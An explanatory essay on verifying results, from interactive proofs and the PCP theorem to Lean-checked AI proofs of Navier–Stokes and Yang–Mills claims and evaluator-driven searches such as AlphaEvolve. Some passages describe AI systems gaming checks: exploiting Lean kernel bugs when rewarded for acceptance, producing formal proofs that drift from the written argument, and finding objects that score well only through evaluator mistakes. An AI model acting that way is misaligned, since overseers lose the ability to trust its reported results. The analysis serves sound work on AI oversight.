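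Faster ways of multiplying matrices exist, so the gap is smaller than the school method suggests. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI presented a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. If this is right, the number of operations needed to multiply must grow as roughly n^2.25 in the proof's arithmetic model, while the number needed to check grows as n^2. That would be a proved gap between solving and checking, which is rare, and it would not depend on whether P equals NP. The gap would be modest, since n^2.25 is only ten times n^2 for matrices with 10,000 rows.

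### Checking a prover far more powerful than the checker

Freivalds' checker runs one random test and computes the result itself. In the 1980s, computer scientists studied what a checker can verify if it can also send questions to the program that makes the claim. In an *interactive proof*, a polynomial-time checker exchanges messages with an untrusted prover that has unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability.

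Questioning helps with claims that have no known short certificate, including the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The method first turns the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, not-x becomes 1 − x, and the clause (x or y or z) becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z), which is 0 only when all three variables are 0. Multiplying the clauses gives F(x, y, z), which equals 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. Adding up F over all assignments therefore counts the solutions, and for the four-clause formula the total is 4.

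Suppose a prover falsely says 5. The checker asks for a function g(x), the sum of F over the values of y and z with x left free. The correct g(x) is 2 for every x, so g(0) + g(1) is 4. To be consistent with 5, the prover has to send a false function, such as g(x) = 2 + x. The checker now picks a random number r from a very large range and tells the prover to justify the value g(r). The true value is 2 and the false function gives 2 + r, so the prover has a new false claim to defend unless r is 0. The checker repeats the step for y and for z. She then computes F at her three random numbers herself and compares the result with the prover's last value.

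In general, g is a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of clauses, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If there are n variables and m clauses, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime p, a false claim passes the check with probability at most nm/p. For 100 variables, 400 clauses and the prime p = 2^127 − 1, that probability is below 10^-33. The checker's work stays manageable, but the method doesn't reduce the work of establishing the claim, and an honest prover may have to add up 2^100 terms.

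In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE. Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. PSPACE contains all of NP and co-NP, and also questions such as which player can force a win in the board game Hex on a board of any size.

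The *PCP theorem* of 1992 (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") shows that anyone who has a certificate for an NP claim can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits, and the number of bits stays the same however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at least one half. Repeating the check brings that probability as close to certainty as desired. An ordinary proof can be wrong in a single line that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but the rewriting spreads the consequences of any error over the whole text. A later version by Irit Dinur makes the proof only slightly longer.

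These theorems strongly support the soundness and independence conditions of the argument for accepting checked results, because they show that a weak checker can test a far more capable prover who may be trying to deceive her. They do not help show that the checked statement matches the claim, which is another condition of the argument. Each method starts from a formula or other exact statement that the checker must read in full and that somebody must have written correctly, and a claim such as "This molecule is safe for patients" has no such form.

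### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The time needed for searching is much less certain than the time needed for checking, so researchers have had to rely on conjectures. One of the most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Trying every assignment of a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2^n steps, and better algorithms have reduced this to about 1.3^n. The hypothesis is that such improvements have a limit. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form, in which there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring polynomial factors.

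On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. According to the technology site Enter.co, OpenAI said the model found the proof on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that a few hours after the announcement, Anthropic said its own model had reached an almost identical proof, also on 16 October. Both companies published their arguments in ordinary prose and in Lean.

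Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms, which can even count the satisfying assignments:

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) multiplies n in the exponent and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, however small c is, which refutes the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant left out, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.5 for 2^256 variables and still 0.31 for 2^1024.

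P versus NP therefore remains open. A polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent no larger than a constant times log n, and this algorithm's exponent stays close to n. The hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so proving it would have settled the question, but P ≠ NP could still be true if the hypothesis is false.

The result also has no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before algorithms of this type overtake the best older ones. In its simplified model of the running time, they are no faster for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. OpenAI itself cautioned in a statement carried by The Tribune that practical improvements "will require significant further research".

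The Lean check illustrates the matching problem. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports that OpenAI's formalisation proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, so the Lean check supports the headline claim. A reader still has to rely on the prose argument or another check for the paper's exact running time.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an outside examination, and they say that taking part does not certify the result. Eurasia Review cites UC San Diego's 19 November description of the examination but reports no outcome. It also mentions a 25 November preprint in which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass give another argument against the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues call the hypothesis false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says that the two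 companies' preprints "claim to refute" it. Two similar proofs, each with a Lean version, are strong evidence, but weaker than two unrelated confirmations would be, because nearly identical arguments could contain the same mistake.

Williams had long doubted the hypothesis in public and told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*. But hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that various problems have no fast algorithm. Brunner and colleagues argue that many of these results still hold, almost unchanged, under an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability in 2^(L^c) steps, where L is the input length and c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because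 their exponent eventually exceeds L^c for every such c.

One example is the search for a closed route that visits every point of a flat network once. The old hypothesis implies that no algorithm for this search can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older conjecture implies a limit that is nearly as strong, ruling out exponents of n^0.49 or any other fixed power of n below one half, but it too is unproven.

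Other results have reversed. Cluster editing means turning a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k links. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to dismiss the conjecture that some algorithm for this problem has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves that any algorithm for 3-SAT yields one for cluster editing, and that the new 3-SAT algorithms make the conjecture true. The first result holds even if both AI proofs fail.

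On 23 November both companies also claimed to have proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain enormous polynomials, such as one with a term for every possible tour of a map. But deciding whether a tour within a given limit exists does not require computing that polynomial, so whether P ≠ NP remains open. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper making the same point. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson has nevertheless written that, for the first time, he feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

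### Wentworth's objection and the reply to it

John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, argues against using P and NP to support a general rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Some people cite that rule as a reason to hand research over to AI systems. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, since it can just print a word and stop, but checking whether a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that feeds its own code to the algorithm and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

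Writing a program and checking one differ more than they seem to, because the writer can pick a single convenient program while the checker has to handle any program. In NP, the searcher and the checker work on the same formula, and the checker also receives a certificate.

Wentworth's critics reply that a checker doesn't have to judge every submission. She can require a proof with each program and reject any submission whose proof she can't follow. Suppose someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and halts when it finds one. Whether it halts depends on whether those axioms are consistent. She asked for a program that halts, so she can reject this one without working that out.

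It is often reasonable to demand that whoever produces a result also supply a way to check it, because the information used to produce the result can make checking easy. For example, anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two 500-digit primes. A stranger who sees only the product has no practical way to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. But the maker knows the primes and can hand them over with Pratt certificates, which are short proofs that each one is prime.

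Demanding a proof excludes good work that comes without one. If a program halts, the full record of its run proves that it does, but that record may be too long for anyone to read. For any sound set of axioms, there are also programs that run forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms.

Wentworth also argues that the difficulty returns when somebody may be trying to fool the checker, because the checker then has to be right about every submission an opponent could devise. His critics point out that in computer security, others can usually confirm a software flaw once someone describes it, so one AI system could search for flaws in another's work. But a flaw is a certificate only that the software is faulty. If people repair the flaw that the system reports and the next search finds nothing, they still don't know whether other flaws remain. In the same way, finding Helsgaun's route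 doesn't prove that no shorter one exists.

The critics have asked for an example of a real flaw that nobody can confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replies that people would mostly not recognise such cases if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

The reply works for results that can come with a proof, such as theorems, factorizations and optimal plans for linear programmes. It is much weaker for a claim such as "this plan has no harmful side effects". Nobody knows what a proof of that would look like, so a checker who insisted on one would have to reject every plan, including the safe ones.

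## Proofs checked by software

A checker can refuse any theorem that comes without a proof, but a long proof in ordinary prose may take a specialist a great deal of time to read. A proof assistant can do most of this work once somebody has formalised the proof, which means writing it in the assistant's formal language. Until recently, this was slow. In 2025 the mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks, even when the computer already had all the concepts the proof used. AI systems have made formalisation much faster. According to OpenAI figures in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI's agents took 17 hours to formalise a 166-page prose solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof may now pass a proof assistant's check before any person has read it.

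### How Lean confirms a proof

Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even, with its proof:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b r s : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * r) (hb : b = 2 * s) :
    a + b = 2 * (r + s) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement. They introduce four whole numbers and two assumptions, ha and hb, and end with the conclusion that a + b is twice a whole number. The last line is the proof. It has Lean replace a with 2r and b with 2s, then use a rule from its library, x(y + z) = xy + xz. Both sides of the equation are now the same, which completes the proof.

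Lean carries out these instructions and builds a longer expression that records the rule used at each step and what the rule is applied to. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the expression. It treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel accepts this function applied to a proof of P as a proof of Q, and rejects the function applied to a proof of anything else. The kernel also has rules for definitions and calculation, but few enough in total that specialists can study them all.

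Lean has automatic methods that try many possible steps, and an AI model can write a whole file of instructions. The kernel checks only the finished expression, so its check does not depend on what produced that expression.

Mathematicians valued software proof checking before AI systems could write long proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks mathematicians like it mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked the people who formalise mathematics to check one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. According to Spektrum, they found after half a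 year that the proof was correct.

### Axioms, unfinished proofs and kernel bugs

A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. Most theorems in Lean's main library depend on at most three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept, and two technical rules about when objects count as equal. Anyone can add more axioms to a file, including false ones. If someone adds 0 = 1, every statement follows from it, and the kernel will accept all the proofs. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the other results it relies on, so a reader can find such additions quickly.

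The same command reveals unfinished proofs. While working on other parts, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will give a warning but let her use the statement as if she had proved it. Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom that proves anything, so it appears in the list.

These checks have mattered in work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics. An open problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a *mass gap*, a minimum energy for any disturbance of empty space. Carvalho (2026), in *Conditional Lean 4 Formalization Exercises Around the Yang-Mills Mass Gap*, published Lean files on the subject and named several AI models as co-authors. The files rest on 353 added axioms, and 21 of the files contain "sorry", which marks a missing proof. Carvalho retracts earlier claims and describes the work as exploratory and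 not a proof.

A clean list of axioms does not show that a theorem is the one people want. The Lean project *lgt* reports "zero sorries, zero project axioms" for its mass gap theorem. But the theorem covers a simplified theory on a grid of points instead of in continuous space, and it holds only for a range of values where the forces are strong. The project states both restrictions plainly, but someone who saw only the words "Yang–Mills mass gap" and "proved in Lean" could easily miss them.

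Definitions can hide more than axioms do. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked Lean users for feedback on a 9,250-line proof of the whole Yang–Mills problem, with no added axioms and no "sorry". The final theorem states that objects with a property called `is_pure_su3_ym` exist. The name suggests Yang–Mills theory, but the kernel does not check whether a definition matches its name. If someone defined the property as "is equal to itself", the theorem would be trivial and Lean would still accept it. Washburn reduced the problem to constants from a framework he had developed, so a reader would have to study that framework to find out what he had proved. About 4,000 of the 9,250 lines set up its basic notions.

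A bug in the kernel could also let a false theorem through. Developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant then called Coq, reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in its kernel. Lean's kernel has had bugs too. People usually find them by constructing strange inputs, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to depend on one. An AI system that makes millions of attempts and gets a reward whenever Lean accepts is more likely to find one. Checking the proof a second time takes little extra work, because Lean can export the finished expression to a separately written checker. A false theorem would then have to get past both programs, which is less likely unless they share a mistake.

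### The claim and the formal statement

In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the Lean file is the artefact and "proof accepted" is the verdict. The kernel, the list of axioms and a second checker help ensure that the verdict is correct for that file. No proof assistant can confirm that the file matches the claim as its author put it in words.

They also distinguish two ways a Lean file can match a paper. It is *statement-faithful* if it proves what the paper claims, with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, including every number. It is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the paper's reasoning. A statement-faithful file is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but an author who wants to know whether her own derivation is right needs the file to be argument-faithful too.

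Lean can correctly accept a proof of the wrong claim, as happened with Erdős problem 124. The problem comes from a collection of questions that Paul Erdős left open. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave it to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted, but the problem has two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

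Both versions start from a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each base and taking the reciprocal gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and these fractions must add up to at least 1. In the easier version, the question is whether every whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. The number 1 counts as a power of every base, so with three bases there are three 1s. For example, 6 = 3 + 1 + 1 + 1.

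The answer is yes, and the proof takes only a few lines. If all the powers are listed in order of size (1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on) and no power exceeds the sum of the powers before it by more than 1, then every whole number can be made. For any power x in the list, the earlier powers of a base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. The earlier powers of all the bases together therefore add up to at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

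The harder version, which Erdős posed with three co-authors in 1996, excludes the 1s and, more generally, all powers with exponents below any chosen value. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is still a sum of the remaining powers, provided the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, the earlier powers can add up to less than x − 1, so the short argument fails. Erdős had also stated the easier version in print, so the Lean statement matched a published wording. But reports that an AI system had solved a problem open for nearly thirty years made its result sound much harder than it was.

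### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The flow might instead *blow up*, meaning that some quantity, such as the fluid's speed, grows without limit in a finite time.

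On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that day. According to noze, the company said it had used about 10,000 agents at once, which took 88 hours to find the solution before the formalisation began. OpenAI then released its paper and a repository of Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the claim in the paper and code was narrower than the one in the announcement. Lean also played a major part in a related project by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

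OpenAI describes the repository as a formalisation of the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that Lean had not checked the argument in that paper, although a reader could easily take OpenAI's description to mean that it had. They begin with a toy example of how this can happen.

The example concerns the polynomial p(x) = x^3 − x^2 − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers wrote a wrong proof of this, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)^2. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. Lean accepted the proof ChatGPT returned, but that proof used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)^2. The Lean proof was valid, but the argument ChatGPT was supposed to translate was still wrong.

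Bastounis and colleagues trace this to the way AI systems produce formal proofs. A system writes a formal version of the proof, runs Lean, and revises the version until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards the system for keeping the original reasoning, and if the original contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it. This is useful if the aim is to prove the theorem, but it means Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written argument is right.

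#### Where the paper and the Lean code differ

Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is its Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a function on a surface that repeats in two directions, and N measures how fast φ changes in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the size of the solution φ and its first m derivatives by a constant times the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

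The difference comes from how the two proofs make a certain sum finite. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, where |k| measures the wave's frequency:

1. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives of the solution can enlarge it by a further factor of about |k|^m.
3. If F has j derivatives of limited size, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−j.

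The paper takes j = m + 4, so the exponents add up to m + 1 − (m + 4) = −3, and the sum of |k|^−3 over all pairs of integers other than (0, 0) is finite. The Lean proof takes j = m + 5 and gets |k|^−4, whose sum is also finite. Its theorem is weaker because it requires one more derivative of F. The Lean proof of blow-up does not use the paper's stronger version, so the mismatch casts no doubt on that result. But anyone who wants to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives elsewhere cannot rely on Lean for it.

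The paper and the Lean file differ more in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound uses one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound also uses a second measure, and the two are hard to compare. At one step the proofs also differ. The paper cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof takes a route that needs only a more elementary fact, possibly because an author can cite a textbook, whereas a Lean file must prove everything it uses or import a proof from the library.

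When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare Lemma 8.6 with the Lean code, it pointed out the extra derivative in less than four minutes. They say that confirming such mismatches by hand is delicate and time-consuming. A search that finds no mismatches doesn't show that there are none, as with flaws in software.

#### What the mismatch leaves standing

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is true, writing that "the Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They object to trusting the paper's intermediate results and arguments because of the Lean check, and they want people to review the paper as they would any other. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

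Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. This is consistent with what the researchers found, and the second proof, if also right, would add support for the theorem. But Lean has checked only one of them. Experts still need to check the prose proof, which people would naturally read to learn why fluids can blow up.

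### Why no program can guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation into Lean. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1. This is simple algebra if n exists, but if the equation has a solution for every whole number, neither n nor r exists.

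Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has a solution, because x can be n and y can be 0, so the textbook's definition fails. Lean will still accept a careless translation, because its library defines the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers as 0. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the algebra is correct for those values. The Lean theorem is true, but it is about a number that the textbook never defined.

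For equations with at least nine unknowns, the theorem shows that no algorithm can always tell whether such an n exists. The proof uses a known result that for any program, one can write an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The textbook's n then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm could always do it even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem. The researchers make the question harder still, without any upper limit, by adding more layers of conditions to the definition.

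This limit is real, but it is narrower than the researchers suggest in their informal summary, which calls faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". The hard part is finding out whether the definition refers to anything, and a translator doesn't have to settle that. It can write "such an n exists" as a separate statement and report that nobody has proved it, just as one can reject a program that comes without a proof that it halts. The researchers acknowledge that a trustworthy translator would often have to give "don't know" as its answer. Their theorem also covers an infinite family of definitions, so it does not imply that any particular paper is hard to translate.

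Eigner and colleagues take the result as a reason to keep a person involved. The theorem gives little support for this by itself, since people have no general method for these cases either. But many ambiguities are about what the author meant, and she can settle those by saying, for example, whether her "natural numbers" include 0 or whether the value 0.37 is exact or rounded.

Experience is a stronger reason for caution. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. It reported in its paper that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the Lean user Jack McCarthy looked through that book and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user found that the algebraic geometry results the project did prove were exactly those already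 in Lean's library. The project had checked whether its translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems. People who knew Lean noticed the errors quickly once they read the statements.

### The Yang–Mills result

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces, and its predictions agree very closely with experiments. But they calculate with approximations, and mathematicians want a proof that there is an exact, consistent theory for the calculations to approximate. The Millennium Prize problem asks for this proof and for a proof that the theory has a mass gap.

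On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence part. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the company as saying that the model had a prose proof on 9 September and that the Lean version was complete on 16 October. Formalising this proof therefore took about five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

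OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form a committee to assess the result. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other members as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On 10 November the committee members declared themselves satisfied. Mint reports that they had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. The prose proof, which the committee at first kept private, is 1,147 pages long, and the members said "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They relied on Lean to check the steps of the proof and on their own judgement to decide whether its statement matched the problem.

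Two of the members had relevant experience. Jaffe helped write the official description of the problem. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already used Lean to construct a quantum field theory in four dimensions and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The particles in that theory do not interact, which makes it much easier to construct than Yang–Mills theory.

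#### What "existence" has to include

The statement for the committee to match was unusually hard to pin down. In their description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, say that mathematicians do not yet have "even a precise definition of quantum gauge theory in four dimensions". (Yang–Mills theory is a gauge theory.) They therefore list what a solution must deliver:

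- The theory must have field operators, the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities at each point, corresponding to certain expressions in the classical theory.
- Its predictions at very short distances must agree with those that physicists already calculate.
- It must satisfy axioms at least as strong as two standard sets, which include the requirement that energy is never negative.
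- It must hold in unlimited four-dimensional space, rather than only in a finite box.
- It must be "non-trivial".

The last requirement rules out a result that is easy to obtain by mistake. A commenter on *Secret Unified Physics Slop* points out that a construction might start from a grid approximation of Yang–Mills theory and arrive in a complicated way at a theory of particles that do not interact. Such a theory satisfies the usual axioms, so proving in Lean only that some theory satisfies them would not be enough.

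#### Woit's objection

Woit argues that OpenAI has not solved the existence part of the problem. He cites a footnote in which Jaffe and Witten write, "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution". Woit says this is the type of existence that OpenAI's model proved.

Compactness arguments show that a limit exists without identifying it. The infinite list 0.9, 0.1, 0.99, 0.01, 0.999, 0.001 and so on approaches no single number, but all its numbers lie between 0 and 1. A theorem guarantees that any such list contains a selection that approaches a limit. Here one selection approaches 1 and another approaches 0. In the Yang–Mills case, mathematicians study approximate theories in larger and larger boxes. A compactness argument can show that some selection of them approaches a theory in unlimited space, but another selection might approach a different theory, and the argument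 alone reveals little about either. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the result says it does not prove that this limit is unique or that there is a mass gap, which fits Woit's description.

But the footnote allows weak existence if "one also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit", and gives "the existence of a mass gap and the axioms" as examples. The dispute is over whether a solution needs both. If it does, nobody can use compactness to solve the existence part without also proving the mass gap, so OpenAI's claim fails. If the examples only illustrate the kind of property required, a proof that the limit satisfies the axioms might be enough. Woit says OpenAI has not established the mass gap or comparable properties.

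Mint reports that the committee reached the opposite verdict, judging that the model had solved the existence part. Jaffe co-wrote the footnote, so his agreement is some evidence that the exception can cover a proof of this kind. But he also belonged to a group formed at OpenAI's request. Edward Witten, the other author of the problem description, called the proof a "very important milestone", which does not commit him to either reading.

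On the wording of the footnote alone, Woit has shown that compactness is not enough by itself, but not that only a mass gap can supply what is missing. The important question is whether the properties of the limit included in the Lean theorem are as strong as the problem description requires. Readers can look up those properties in the Lean code. Whatever the footnote means, the model proved that a theory with those properties exists, and it did not prove the mass gap. Whether that amounts to "half of a Millennium problem" depends on what two physicists meant by the footnote, which Lean cannot settle.

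OpenAI's announcement went beyond this statement by also claiming existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and for a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. The committee's November verdict on the existence part of the Millennium problem does not support either claim. Each claim needs its own formal statement and someone to compare that statement with the announcement's wording.

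### What people still have to read

Someone who wants to know whether a Lean-checked theorem is true can skip the proof. She has to read the formal statement, the list of axioms, and each definition the statement depends on, until she reaches standard library definitions that many other people have already examined.

For some theorems this takes almost no time. Bastounis and colleagues mention a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's AI. Reading it at one line a second for forty hours a week would take about 90 weeks. The theorem itself is one sentence: if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. That sentence uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so there is hardly anything else to check.

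Yang–Mills theory is at the other end of the range. A reader has to follow definitions of fields, symmetries, limits and axioms, and know the physics well enough to notice if one of them is too weak. At one line a second, the million lines of Lean would take about seven working weeks to read, and following the 1,147 pages of prose would probably take much longer. The committee announced its verdict fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement, which is a rough guide to the time saved, since some members may have started earlier. The saving can also be small. In Washburn's project, a reader would need to study more than two fifths of the code.

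Some tests make this reading more reliable. Eigner and colleagues recommend translating the formal statement literally back into words and comparing it with the original claim. They also suggest changing one assumption or number at a time and running the check again. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, either the proof never used it or the formal statement does not mean what people think. Readers can also test a definition on familiar cases. For example, a definition of "non-trivial Yang–Mills theory" should exclude the theory of non-interacting particles that Douglas and his colleagues constructed, and a reader could ask for a Lean proof that it does.

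A mathematician who wants to use part of the argument has more to read. Suppose she needs the bound from Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper for her own problem. If her problem allows m + 5 derivatives, she can use the Lean version without following its proof. If it allows only m + 4, she has to work through the paper's proof of the lemma or have someone formalise the stronger bound.

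## Constructions scored by a program

In many open problems in mathematics, the goal is to find an object rather than a proof, such as the largest possible set of points that obeys some rule. A short program can check that a proposed object obeys the rule and measure it, so nobody has to formalise an argument first. Since 2023 AI systems have set records on such problems by running the scoring program, or *evaluator*, thousands or millions of times during the search. These repeated checks make the search much more effective, but they also create many chances to find an object that scores well only because of a mistake in the evaluator.

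### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first well-known system of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a simple starting program.
2. The system picks two of the better programs so far, shows them to a language model in order of score, and asks for a new version.
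3. It runs the new program and scores the output. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce something invalid.
4. It stores the remaining programs and returns to step 2, favouring those that are short and score well.

The system keeps separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas. Periodically, it replaces the worse half of the populations with new ones, each starting from a copy of a top program from the better half. The published results took about a million samples from the language model.

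*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and usually needs only thousands of samples from its stronger models. The programs it evolves are often search methods themselves. Each of these gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. People may be unable to follow how a chain of such programs reached its result, but they can still examine the object.

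Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports a test on 67 problems, including some where the system fell short of known results. It did best when a small improvement in the construction gave a small improvement in the score, and when an expert supplied hints.

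Some of the records were soon beaten. One problem is to find a constant in an inequality about functions. Mathematicians knew that the constant was between 0.88922 and 1. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 0.8962, two mathematicians raised it to 0.901564 by another method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then reached 0.961. Other groups have since built open versions of the system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's published ones on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

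Writing the evaluator can be easy or very hard. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but their problems came with exact definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out of the evaluator only when they saw the first results.

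### Checking a cap set

FunSearch's best-known result is a *cap set*, a set of points in which no three lie on a line, with 512 points in eight dimensions. Each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible points. Three different points lie on a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. The card game Set uses the same rule in four dimensions.

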